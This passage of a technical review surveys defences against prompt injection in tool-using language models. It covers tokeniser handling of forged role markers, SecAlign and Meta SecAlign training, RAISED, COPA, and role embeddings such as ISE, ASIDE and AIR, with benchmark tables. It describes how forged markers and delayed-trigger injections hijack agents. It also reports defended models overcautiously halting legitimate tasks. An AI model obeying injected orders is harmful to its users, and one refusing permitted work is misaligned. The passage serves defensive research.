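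Splitting the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the sequence, and that alone might disturb an attack. Zhan and colleagues therefore built a control that keeps the reserved tokens but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool output, so that the sequence grows by exactly the same number of tokens. The effect of the reserved tokens is then

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split),

where ASR is the attack success rate, "matched" is the control and "split" is the version with subwords. On Llama 3.1 8B the attack succeeded in 97.8% of cases in the control and 39.7% with subwords. The gap is 97.8 − 39.7 = 58.1 percentage points, or 58.2 before rounding. The table shows the results for 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wants a harmful tool call.

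| Model | Reserved tokens | Reserved tokens, matched length | Ordinary subwords | Plain-word labels, no markers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, as the first two columns of percentages show. In another 400 cases, in which the attacker wants to steal data, the gaps for the first three models were 50.2, 65.5 and 39.3 points. The gaps for these three families therefore range from 39 to 66 points overall, with the text unchanged throughout. On Llama and Seed-OSS, forged markers encoded as subwords worked less well than no markers.

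Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of 8 points for harmful tool calls and one indistinguishable from zero for data theft, because the characters of the markers were nearly enough by themselves. The model's reasoning seems to be the cause. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, and when the researchers suppressed this, attack success with subwords fell from 75.3% to 35.8% and the gap widened to 49.8 points. Apparently the model can infer from the text that a new message has begun, which is a slower form of role confusion. An earlier study reported that splitting the markers had no effect on this model, but it measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which was already close to 100% and stayed there even when far fewer attacks succeeded. In AgentDojo's longer tasks, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

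Zhan and colleagues also left the tokens in place and replaced only the embedding at each forged marker. On Llama, attacks succeeded 58.4% of the time when the replacement was the average embedding of the marker's subwords, and 96.1% of the time when it was the embedding of a different reserved token. A filter that blocks only the role markers would therefore be too narrow. In three pairs of models from before and after instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model), the tuned model always responded more strongly to reserved tokens. The training that teaches a model to use role markers therefore also seems to make forged ones more effective.

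The usual remedy is a setting in Hugging Face tokenisers that encodes special tokens as ordinary subwords, but it applies only to tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations leave out the tool-protocol tokens, which mark where a tool call or a tool output begins and ends. Zhan and colleagues found this omission in 33 of the 67 distinct configurations used by the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, affecting 255 of the models. Forged markers made only from these tokens still produced gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points. A more reliable method is to tokenise trusted and untrusted text separately, using a tokeniser for the untrusted text that cannot produce any reserved token, though the application must then track which text is untrusted.

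Careful tokenising removes an easy and powerful attack by keeping reserved tokens out of untrusted text. But attackers who search for substitutes for those tokens recover most of the success rate they lost, so the model still has to treat the remaining text as data.

### Training the model to rank its sources

In April 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank its sources and follow the higher-ranked one when instructions conflict. The model should therefore follow the user's request over an order in a tool output. The training examples show the right answer to such conflicts. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) report in *SecAlign* that OpenAI deployed the method in GPT-4o mini. Yet in tests by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini obeyed the system message in fewer than half of the conflicts. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues,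 training on data of this kind made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to roles.

StruQ, another method from 2024, deals with just two sources, a trusted instruction and untrusted data. Special delimiters separate them, and as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes, a filter deletes those delimiters from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

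*L* = −log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*),

where *x* is the input including the injection, and *y*⁺ is the answer to the trusted instruction. A model that gives this answer a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

StruQ reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to almost zero, but more than half of the attacks succeeded when a program optimised the injected text against the model. Chen and colleagues suspected that the loss function used in training was responsible. Making one output of a two-output classifier more likely always makes the other less likely, but a language model has so many possible answers that training can raise the probability of the right one without much reducing the probability of the one the attacker wants.

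### Learning from the wrong answer as well

SecAlign therefore trains on both answers. Chen and colleagues take a standard collection of instructions with data and answers, and insert an instruction from one example into the data of another. A request for a recipe might come with the name of a dish followed by an unrelated history question. The recipe is the desirable answer *y*⁺, and the answer to the history question is the undesirable answer *y*⁻. Nobody has to label anything by hand. The method then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model to prefer one answer to another. Its loss is

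*L* = −log σ( *β* log[ π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ] − *β* log[ π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ] ).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The two models start out identical, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

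Suppose training doubles the recipe's probability and divides the history answer's by 100. With *β* = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 100), or about 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.46. Training can lower the loss further by making the recipe more likely, the history answer less likely, or both.

SecAlign's results were very good by the standards of 2024. Handwritten attacks never succeeded, and the strongest optimised attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded in 8% of cases, with no apparent loss of utility. The model had trained only on simple injections, so some of this resistance carried over to types of attack that were not in its training data. In later tests, however, SecAlign lost accuracy on prompts with worked examples or several turns, and adaptive attacks often defeated it.

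SecAlign also did worse than expected on the tasks that matter most for tool misuse. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the original recipe to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and tested the resulting model as an agent. Its utility on WASP, the web-browsing benchmark, fell from 62.2% to 45.9%. The team, which overlaps with SecAlign's, traced the losses to two features of the training data.

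The injected instruction always came at the end of the data in the training examples, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. No tool output had arrived yet, so the user's request was the last instruction, and a model trained this way returned an empty answer. Wang and colleagues found a similar position shortcut, but their model learned to follow instructions at the start of the text rather than ignore those at the end. Meta SecAlign instead puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data.

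The other was the source of the example answers, an old OpenAI model called text-davinci-003. Meta SecAlign has the undefended model write the answers itself. The model answers the clean task to produce *y*⁺ and the injected task alone to produce *y*⁻. Meta SecAlign also adds a new role called "input" to the chat template for untrusted text. The table shows what each change contributes on the 70B model. In the last three columns, the injected instructions come at the beginning or the end.

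| | Undefended | Own answers, injection at end | Own answers | text-davinci-003 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 57.7% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 7.7% |
| WASP utility | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 28.5% |

Both changes are necessary, since either one alone leaves AgentDojo utility at 15.5%. Attack success is 0% in those two columns because the assistant does very little. Training on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, gave worse results than training on the model's own answers, presumably because part of the training went into imitating GPT-5's style. With both changes, AgentDojo utility was far higher than for the undefended model, so the training must have changed more than resistance to injection.

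Meta SecAlign was trained only on single exchanges without tool calls, so its success on agent tasks is encouraging. But *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that a model trained this way can seem to ignore an injected order and still carry it out later. It tested the released 70B model on AgentDojo with two kinds of injection. Orders to act immediately succeeded in 18.7% of cases on the undefended Llama and in none on Meta SecAlign. The other kind told the model to act after the user's next message. On Meta SecAlign, none of these orders took effect when the model first read them, but 11.8% did after the user's next message, compared with 17.1% on the undefended model. By then the newest text was a harmless message from the user, and the order was part of the conversation's history.

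### A defence that the developer can switch off

Fine-tuning changes the model for everyone who uses it, including people whose application never reads untrusted text. DefensiveTokens, a method from 2025, avoids this by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It trains only a handful of new embeddings, which don't correspond to any words and which the application places before the rest of the input. Every later token can attend to them, so they can influence how the model processes everything that follows, much as a written warning does. A developer who doesn't need the protection can leave them out and use the original model. But the embeddings don't indicate who wrote which part of the text, so the model still depends on the chat template for that.

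### Matching the model's behaviour without the attack

Both SecAlign recipes teach the model to avoid the answer that an injected instruction asks for, but give it little practice at following legitimate guidance in a tool output. Dhouib and colleagues illustrate the result with an assistant that has to change a password using a verification code emailed by the website. The undefended Gemma model reads the code and finishes the job. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, even though the user has told it to complete the task alone. Of seven such tasks, a Gemma model trained with the Meta SecAlign recipe left four unfinished, and one trained with ordinary fine-tuning left all seven unfinished. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the results don't show how common it is.

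The DPO loss itself also has a weakness, because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. In the recipe example, training doubled the probability of the right answer and divided that of the wrong one by 100. If it had instead halved the first and divided the second by 400, the loss would be the same, although the model would have become less likely to give the right answer.

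RAISED replaces the preference between two answers with a direct target, which is what the model would have done without the attack. A frozen copy of the model acts as teacher and a trainable copy as student. In the inbox example, the teacher processes the emails without the stranger's order, and the software records its probabilities for each next token. The student then processes either the same emails or a version with the order added, and training pushes its probabilities towards the teacher's in both cases. The loss is

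*L* = E[ Σᵢ *D*( *q*ᵢ ‖ *p*(· | *h*ᵢ) ) ], with *D*( *q* ‖ *p* ) = Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log( *q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*) ),

where *q*ᵢ is the teacher's distribution for token *i*, *h*ᵢ is the clean or injected text before that token, *p* is the student's distribution and *v* runs over the possible next tokens. The divergence *D* is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose there are just two possible next tokens, one that starts the summary and one that starts a tool call, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. If the stranger's order moves the student to 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training reduces it by undoing the effect of the order.

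The training data also comes from the model itself. The model generates small simulated environments, each with three to six working tools, a user request and a program that checks whether the request was fulfilled. It then attempts the tasks, and the researchers keep those whose solutions pass the check, 10,000 for each model. Many tasks require the model to act on information in a tool output, such as an error message that names the correct record. Some of this legitimate guidance is deliberately worded like an injection, so that tone alone is not a reliable clue. The model writes the injections in a separate step, without access to the user's request.

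The table compares RAISED with the Meta SecAlign recipe, which Dhouib and colleagues retrained on each model.

| Model and defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, none | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B, Meta SecAlign recipe | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
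| Nemotron-3-Nano, none | 48.5% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, Meta SecAlign recipe | 50.2% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, RAISED | 50.2% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, none | 88.7% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Meta SecAlign recipe | 88.7% | 1.9% | 70.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RAISED | 87.3% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 0.1% |

RAISED's advantage over the Meta SecAlign recipe is clearest for Gemma on AgentDyn, where every task includes a helpful instruction in outside content. Both methods stop nearly all the attacks, but the recipe lowers utility by 16 points and RAISED lowers it by fewer than two. Training adds little on Qwen, where delimiters and a warning in the system message reduced attack success to 0.9% on AgentDojo and 0.5% on AgentDyn, with slightly higher utility than RAISED.

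The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Meta SecAlign models trained on about 5,000 examples, half as many as RAISED and far fewer than in the original recipe. Doubling the training on Nemotron reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the score on a programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. In a more controlled experiment on Gemma, both methods used the same data. With ordinary tool-calling conversations, AgentDyn utility was 48.6% for DPO and 55.5% for RAISED's loss. With the self-generated tasks, it was 55.6% and 60.0%, so both the loss and the data seem to help. Much of the data's benefit came from the tasks with legitimate guidance, since utility fell to 56.7% when the researchers stopped steering the model towards such tasks.

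RAISED weakened the injected text's effect on Gemma's activations but did not remove it. At the layer where this effect was largest, the relative change in activations was 0.45 in the undefended model and 0.23 after training.

All the attacks in these tests were static, meaning nobody adapted them to the defended model. Dhouib and colleagues tried an automated method that learns from earlier attempts, but in most cases it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly decline to count this as evidence of robustness. RAISED also preserves the mistakes of the teacher, which is the undefended model. If the teacher would send the summary to the wrong person without any attack, the student learns to do the same.

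### Training again as attacks change

A defence trained on fixed data may become outdated as attackers find new approaches. *COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) treats this as a continual learning problem, in which a model has to learn new things without forgetting old ones. The method freezes Llama 3.1 8B and trains a small set of additional weights, first on 102 examples of general security prompts and then on nine types of injection, one after another.

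At each step the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and an automatic judge gives each a reward *r* of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *s*,

where *μ* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. If one of four answers is safe, its advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. If all four are safe, there is nothing to learn from the prompt.

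To limit forgetting, COPA mixes in old examples and favours those the model currently handles worst. For each stored example, it computes a margin *m*, the log-probability of a safe answer minus that of an unsafe one. It then draws examples with probability proportional to exp(−*m*/*η*). With *η* = 1, an example with a margin of 0 is drawn about seven times as often as one with a margin of 2.

Attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time against COPA, compared with 22.1% against SecAlign and 10.4% against LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens inputs. The success rate against COPA rose to 16.3% when old examples were drawn at random instead of by margin, and to 33.5% when DPO replaced reinforcement learning. This suggests that DPO is poorly suited to learning one attack after another, though SecAlign's developers don't use it that way. Sood and colleagues retrained all the rival defences on the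 sequence of attacks used in their study, so the comparison may understate how well those defences work with their original training.

The evidence on utility is weak. On GPQA, a difficult science test with four options per question, COPA scored 31% and the undefended model scored 30%. Guessing would get 25%, so the test could hardly detect a loss of utility. Some rival defences scored as low as 13.6%, well below guessing, probably because they failed to give answers in the expected form.

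COPA has no tests with tool calls, and its reward may not suit them. The judge checks whether an answer is safe, not whether the model did what the user asked, so a refusal could get the full reward. Forwarding a bank statement is harmless when the user wants it, and if the judge rates that action as safe, training would not lead the model to refuse when a stranger orders it. In Ye and colleagues' terms, this looks more like attack memorisation than role perception.

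*PIPETTE* (2026) targets the boundary between instructions and data more directly, using reinforcement learning to train agents to reason about that boundary before they act. The reward depends on the outcome of the whole task, and a second model checks the reasoning at each step. During training, unlike in deployment, the defender knows exactly which words the attacker inserted. PIPETTE uses this knowledge to reward individual tokens, which gives the model more precise feedback than a single score for everything it did.

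## Does it help to embed data tokens differently?

Training can teach a model to act on role markers, but the markers appear only at the edges of a message, and the words between them have the same embeddings whoever wrote them. A more direct approach is to give a word a different embedding when it is data, so that every token carries its role from the start. An attacker can't forge that role through the text itself, because the application assigns it according to where the text came from.

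### Separate streams

An early forum post, *Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks*, argued for building the separation into the model's architecture. According to the post, a model can learn roles from markers, since a circuit of about two neurons can detect whether a token comes before or after a marker. But the information is then available only after the second or third layer, and it is only as reliable as the training that produced the circuit. Attackers search for the rare inputs on which such a circuit fails, so a model that is right 99.99% of the time may still be insecure.

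The post proposes one stack of layers for the trusted prompt and another for the untrusted input. A third stack writes the answer, using separate attention heads to draw on each of the other two. A simpler version keeps the usual architecture and reserves one number in each token's vector to mark its role, such as +1 for the prompt, −1 for the input and −0.5 for the model's own output. The post notes that all such designs guarantee only that the model has the label, not that it acts on it. *PICO* (Goertzel and Yibelo, 2025) later proposed a similar scheme, with two channels that merge only at a controlled gate.

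In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate streams, mainly so that a model could read, reason and write at the same time. At each step, the model takes in one token from every input stream and produces one for every output stream. Positions in each stream start at zero, and a learned vector added to each token's embedding identifies its stream.

For their security tests, they took two base models, which have not yet had instruction tuning, and trained them on Alpaca, a common collection of about 50,000 instructions with answers and no attacks. One version of each model had a single stream, and the other had separate streams for system, user and assistant. The tests include handwritten attacks from StruQ that also appear in the other studies below. Each attack is meant to make the model print a fixed word. The in-domain attacks put the injected text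 at the end of the data, and the out-of-domain ones put it at both the beginning and the end.

Separate streams reduced in-domain attack success from 76.0% to 42.2% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 80.7% to 41.9% on Qwen3 4B. On Gandalf, a set of attempts to extract a password from the system message, attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time. The comparison changes the position numbers, the embeddings and the layout together, so it can't show which of them helped. Wang and colleagues had already found that a gap in the position numbers helps on its own. The security test had no stream for tool output, and the attacks arrived in the user's stream.

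### A learned vector for each role

Marking each token's embedding does not require separate streams. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, borrowed a device from BERT, an older language model that used added vectors to tell apart two passages in its input. Their method, ISE for short, has one such vector for each of four roles: system, user, data and the model's output. A token *t* with role *r* enters the model as

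*x* = *E*[*t*] + *S*[*r*],

where *E*[*t*] is the token's usual embedding and *S*[*r*] is the vector for its role. Suppose the embedding of "send" is (3, 1), the vector for the user is (0.1, 0.2) and the vector for data is (0.2, −0.4). In the user's request the word enters as (3.1, 1.2), and in an email it enters as (3.2, 0.6). Fine-tuning learns the role vectors along with the rest of the model. They add very little to its size. With four roles and 4,096 dimensions, as in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, there are 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 new numbers.

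Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on Alpaca, with and without added injections, and compared ISE with special delimiter tokens. The table shows the average attack success rate on the StruQ attacks.

| Training data | Attacks | Delimiters | ISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | In-domain | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary instructions | Out-of-domain | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| With injections | In-domain | 0.8% | 0.2% |
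| With injections | Out-of-domain | 17.1% | 9.7% |

ISE did better in every row, and scores on a general test of answer quality differed by at most 1.5 points. But training on injections made a much bigger difference than ISE. A second experiment, on Llama 3 8B, showed a similar pattern. ISE reduced in-domain attack success from 49.8% to 25.4% when the training data contained no attacks, but only from 22.5% to 17.4% when the data contained examples of the instruction hierarchy, including attacks. The benefits of the role vectors and the training seem to partly overlap.

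Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited protection against adaptive attacks. Later studies that used ISE as a baseline found mixed results even against simpler attacks.

### Rotating the data

ASIDE, short for "Architecturally Separated Instruction-Data Embeddings", comes from a team that overlaps with the one behind SEP. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding of every data token instead of adding something to it. The method takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

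(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …).

If the embedding of "send" is (3, 1), its data version is (−1, 3). Both vectors have length √(9 + 1) = √10, or about 3.2, and they are at a right angle because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The same holds for any number of pairs, so every word's data version is at a right angle to its instruction version. By comparison, the two ISE versions of "send" in the example above are only about 11 degrees apart.

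The model could also learn a second, unrelated embedding for every word. That would double the size of the embedding table and require a lot of training text with every token's role labelled. As with the two vocabularies in the Preamble patent, the model would have to learn each word twice. A rotation avoids this because it turns all the embeddings in the same way, preserving the angles between them. If "send" and "forward" have similar embeddings, so do their data versions. Rotation adds no parameters, but an existing model needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors.

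Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on a version of Alpaca, again without any attacks. They trained each model with ASIDE, with ISE and with the ordinary architecture. The ordinary architecture was a fairly strong baseline because it had marker tokens around the instruction and the data, and text stating which was which. The table shows the SEP scores for four of the models.

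| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, ISE | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, ordinary | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

ASIDE raised separation considerably and utility slightly on these four models, which is a good result given that its training included no attacks. ISE did no better than the ordinary architecture, and did worse on two models. When the researchers varied the rotation angle from 22.5 to 180 degrees on Qwen3 8B, separation was highest at 90.

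Across all six models, separation rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Mistral 7B had the largest gain, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. The researchers attribute this drop to a brittle utility measure, since the model's answers did slightly better than before on a general quality test. They may be right about the model's overall usefulness, but SEP computes separation only from the requests that a model answers when they are in the instruction, so the 44.1-point gain is based on a much smaller set of items than before. Utility also fell on Llama 3.1 8B, from 70.3% to 63.0%.

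The next table gives the average attack success rate across the six models. BIPIA is a benchmark for indirect injection. Its text tasks include answering questions about emails and web pages, and its code tasks hide the attack in code.

| Attacks | Ordinary | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-domain | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-domain | 45.0% | 36.0% |

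The BIPIA text result is the most convincing, because attack success fell on all six models. The StruQ averages are less convincing, because two models account for nearly the whole gain on the out-of-domain attacks. Attack success fell from 45.3% to 7.6% on Qwen3 8B and from 24.3% to 10.8% on Mistral 7B, but averaged about 50% on the other four models with or without ASIDE. Mistral also lost utility, and the ordinary version of Qwen3 gave very unstable results, with a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs.

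Results for direct injection were also uneven. With ASIDE, average attack success fell by 9.4 points on the Gandalf test set and 8.6 on TensorTrust, but by only 2.7 on Purple and not at all on RuLES. On Llama 3.1 8B, RuLES attacks succeeded more often with ASIDE (78.4%) than without it (66.0%).

ISE was about as vulnerable to the indirect attacks as the ordinary architecture, and somewhat more vulnerable to the out-of-domain ones. Wu and colleagues had found a clear benefit against the same kind of attack, so how much an added vector helps seems to depend on the model and the details of training.

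### What the rotation changes inside the model

To find out why the two methods differed, Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a token belonged to the instruction or the data. In half of the prompts they replaced the data with another instruction, so that the probes could learn little from the wording. With the ordinary architecture, a probe could make the distinction reliably only after several layers. With ISE and ASIDE, probes were perfectly accurate at the embedding, because the software had just added the signal there. In the later layers, where the comparison is more useful, accuracy for ISE fell to roughly the level of the ordinary model, while accuracy for ASIDE remained the highest.

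A model could in principle learn to undo a rotation in its first few layers and then process tokens as before. The researchers tested this by comparing the final token's activation in each modified model with that in the ordinary model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle. For ASIDE, the similarity started near 0, rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and ended at about 0.7. For ISE, it rose above 0.9. Training apparently undid some of ASIDE's rotation, but it undid more of the effect of the vector that ISE adds.

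They also looked for a direction in the activations that represents the concept "this is an instruction" by training a classifier at layer 15 on examples of instructions and non-instructions. They then applied it to 1,000 SEP items with the extra request in the data. The concept was wrongly active on 39% of the tokens in those requests in the ordinary model and 15% in the ASIDE model. For data tokens in general, the figures were 12% and 5%.

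This result is weaker than it looks. When the researchers trained the classifier for ASIDE, they rotated the non-instructions but not the instructions, as would happen in real use, so the classifier could have partly learned to detect the rotation itself. If so, it would label fewer data tokens as instructions even if the model were just as likely to follow instructions in the data.

The best evidence that the rotation matters comes from an intervention on 1,000 SEP items. The researchers gave the tokens of the extra request unrotated embeddings in the trained ASIDE model and left the rest of the data rotated. The model then carried out the request almost twice as often. The words, their positions and the model's weights were unchanged, so the embeddings must have caused the difference. This is a cleaner test than Mogford's attempt to push activations along a probe's direction, because training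 had already taught the model to associate this change with a role. The result also shows that the model is far from strict separation, since it carried out more than half as many requests when their tokens were rotated as when they were unrotated.

### Adding the signal at every layer

The probe results for ISE fit an explanation in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) had suspected that earlier methods were weak because a role signal given only at the input loses its effect as it passes through the model. Each layer adds its output to a token's activation, so the role signal can become a smaller part of the total. For example, if the role vector has a length of 1 and the activation grows from a length of 10 to 100, the role vector falls from a tenth of the activation's length to a hundredth. Later layers can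 preserve the role information, but only if training encourages this.

Their method, AIR, therefore supplies the role again at every layer:

*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *S*ⱼ[*r*ᵢ].

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the activation of token *i* as it enters layer *j*, *r*ᵢ is the token's role, and *S*ⱼ is layer *j*'s own table of role vectors. Another table applies after the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so with three roles and 4,096 dimensions the method adds 33 × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 parameters, or about 0.005% of the model's total. Kariyappa and Suh point to a precedent in how models handle word order. Early designs added position information only at the input, but many later ones add it inside every layer.

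They fine-tuned three base models on Alpaca and then trained them further on examples with injections, using either ordinary fine-tuning or DPO. Handwritten attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time even before the second stage, so they revealed little difference between the methods. An adaptive attack was more informative. In this attack, a program with full access to the model's weights optimised the injected text. The table shows its success rate.

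| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row, between 1.4 and 9.3 times lower than the better of the other two. ISE beat delimiters on the two larger models but did worse on the smallest. AIR barely reduced utility except on Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary fine-tuning, where the answer-quality score dropped by 4.2%. The rates would probably be higher against a more persistent attacker, because the program had only 50 steps against the fine-tuned models and 200 against the DPO models, and its attacks were still improving with more steps.

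The results with Qwen2.5 support the idea that the size of the signal matters. Its activations are much larger than those of the Llama models, and role vectors with the usual starting values had too little effect on them. Kariyappa and Suh made the starting values five times larger for this model, which improved the defence, and they made the same change to ISE.

However, they did not measure whether the signal fades, and ASIDE's signal stayed readable in later layers even though it enters only at the input. A signal that changes the embedding enough may therefore not need repeating. Neither study tests the other's method, so it is unclear whether one large change at the input works better than small ones throughout, or whether combining them would help.

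A more recent design also suggests that a vector at the input may not be enough. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) combine a learned vector for each source with a learned limit on attention to untrusted text. When they switched off the limit in a trained Llama 3 8B but kept the vectors, attack success on a test derived from SEP rose from 0.7% to 72.0%, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model. But the model had been trained with the limit in place, so it had little need to rely on the vectors. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the vectors would work in a model trained without the limit.

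### Small models and single exchanges

The evidence for ISE, ASIDE and AIR comes from tests in which the model never calls a tool. Each test is a single exchange with one instruction and one piece of data, whereas a tool-calling assistant goes through many rounds in which instructions, tool outputs and its own tool calls alternate.

The models are also small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and they learned to follow instructions from at most a few hundred thousand examples. Commercial models get far more training, some of it specifically on roles. ISE's benefit shrank when the training data included attacks, so role embeddings might add less to a model that already handles markers well, but they might add more if a larger model can make better use of a clear signal. No published result here settles this, and only a developer who can modify and retrain the model can test it.

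Changing the embeddings is no substitute for training against injection. With ASIDE and no such training, 28.1% of the simple in-domain attacks still succeeded, whereas Wu and colleagues got below 1% with plain delimiters and training on injections. The case for adding role embeddings to such training is stronger, since AIR greatly reduced the success of optimised attacks on models that already had it, though some attacks still got through. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect prevention is impossible while instructions and data share one representational space without enforced separation.

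### Someone has to assign the roles

All these methods depend on the application knowing each token's role before the model processes it. *SecPO* (2026), a study of training against injection, argues that it is clear in most real cases which inputs deserve trust. It counts a user's command and an email from someone the user knows as trusted, and a random email or a copied paragraph as untrusted. When the user asks for a simple summary of the inbox, the application can easily label the request as an instruction and the emails as data, and a stranger who emails the user can't change either label.

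Zverev and colleagues use an email client as an example and hold that the contents of emails should always be data. That rule fails when the user has delegated authority to Ana, because it would lead the model to ignore her request along with the stranger's. The application could label her email as an instruction, but it would first have to work out from the user's own words that she has this authority. Labelling by sender might also be too coarse, because Ana's email may quote a message from somebody else. The same problem can arise in the user's request if the user has pasted in a paragraph from a web page. Zverev and colleagues leave open how a system might infer roles while it runs.

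## Can attention be kept away from orders in untrusted text?

Changing a token's embedding marks the token as data, but later layers may not use that mark. Attention allows more direct control because information moves between tokens only through attention heads. The order in the stranger's email can affect a tool call only if some heads give weight to the email's tokens, and the software that runs the model can change those attention weights.

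Attention weights also seem to shift during an attack. *Attention Tracker*, by Hung, Ko and colleagues, describes a "distraction effect" in which certain heads move their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Blocking all attention to the email would prevent this but would also stop the model from summarising it, so a useful defence has to weaken the injected instruction while keeping the email's content available.

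### Raising attention to the instruction

One option is to leave the data alone and strengthen the instruction. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called InstABoost. Before a head computes its attention weights, it has a score *s*ⱼ = *q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d* for each token *j*. InstABoost adds a constant *B* to the score of every instruction token, in every head and layer:

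*s*′ⱼ = *s*ⱼ + *B* if token *j* belongs to the instruction, and *s*′ⱼ = *s*ⱼ otherwise.

The attention formula exponentiates the scores, so adding *B* to an instruction token's score multiplies its weight by e^*B* before the head normalizes the weights to sum to 1. If one instruction token and one other token have equal scores, each normally gets half of the attention. With *B* = log 10, or about 2.3, the instruction token gets 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91.

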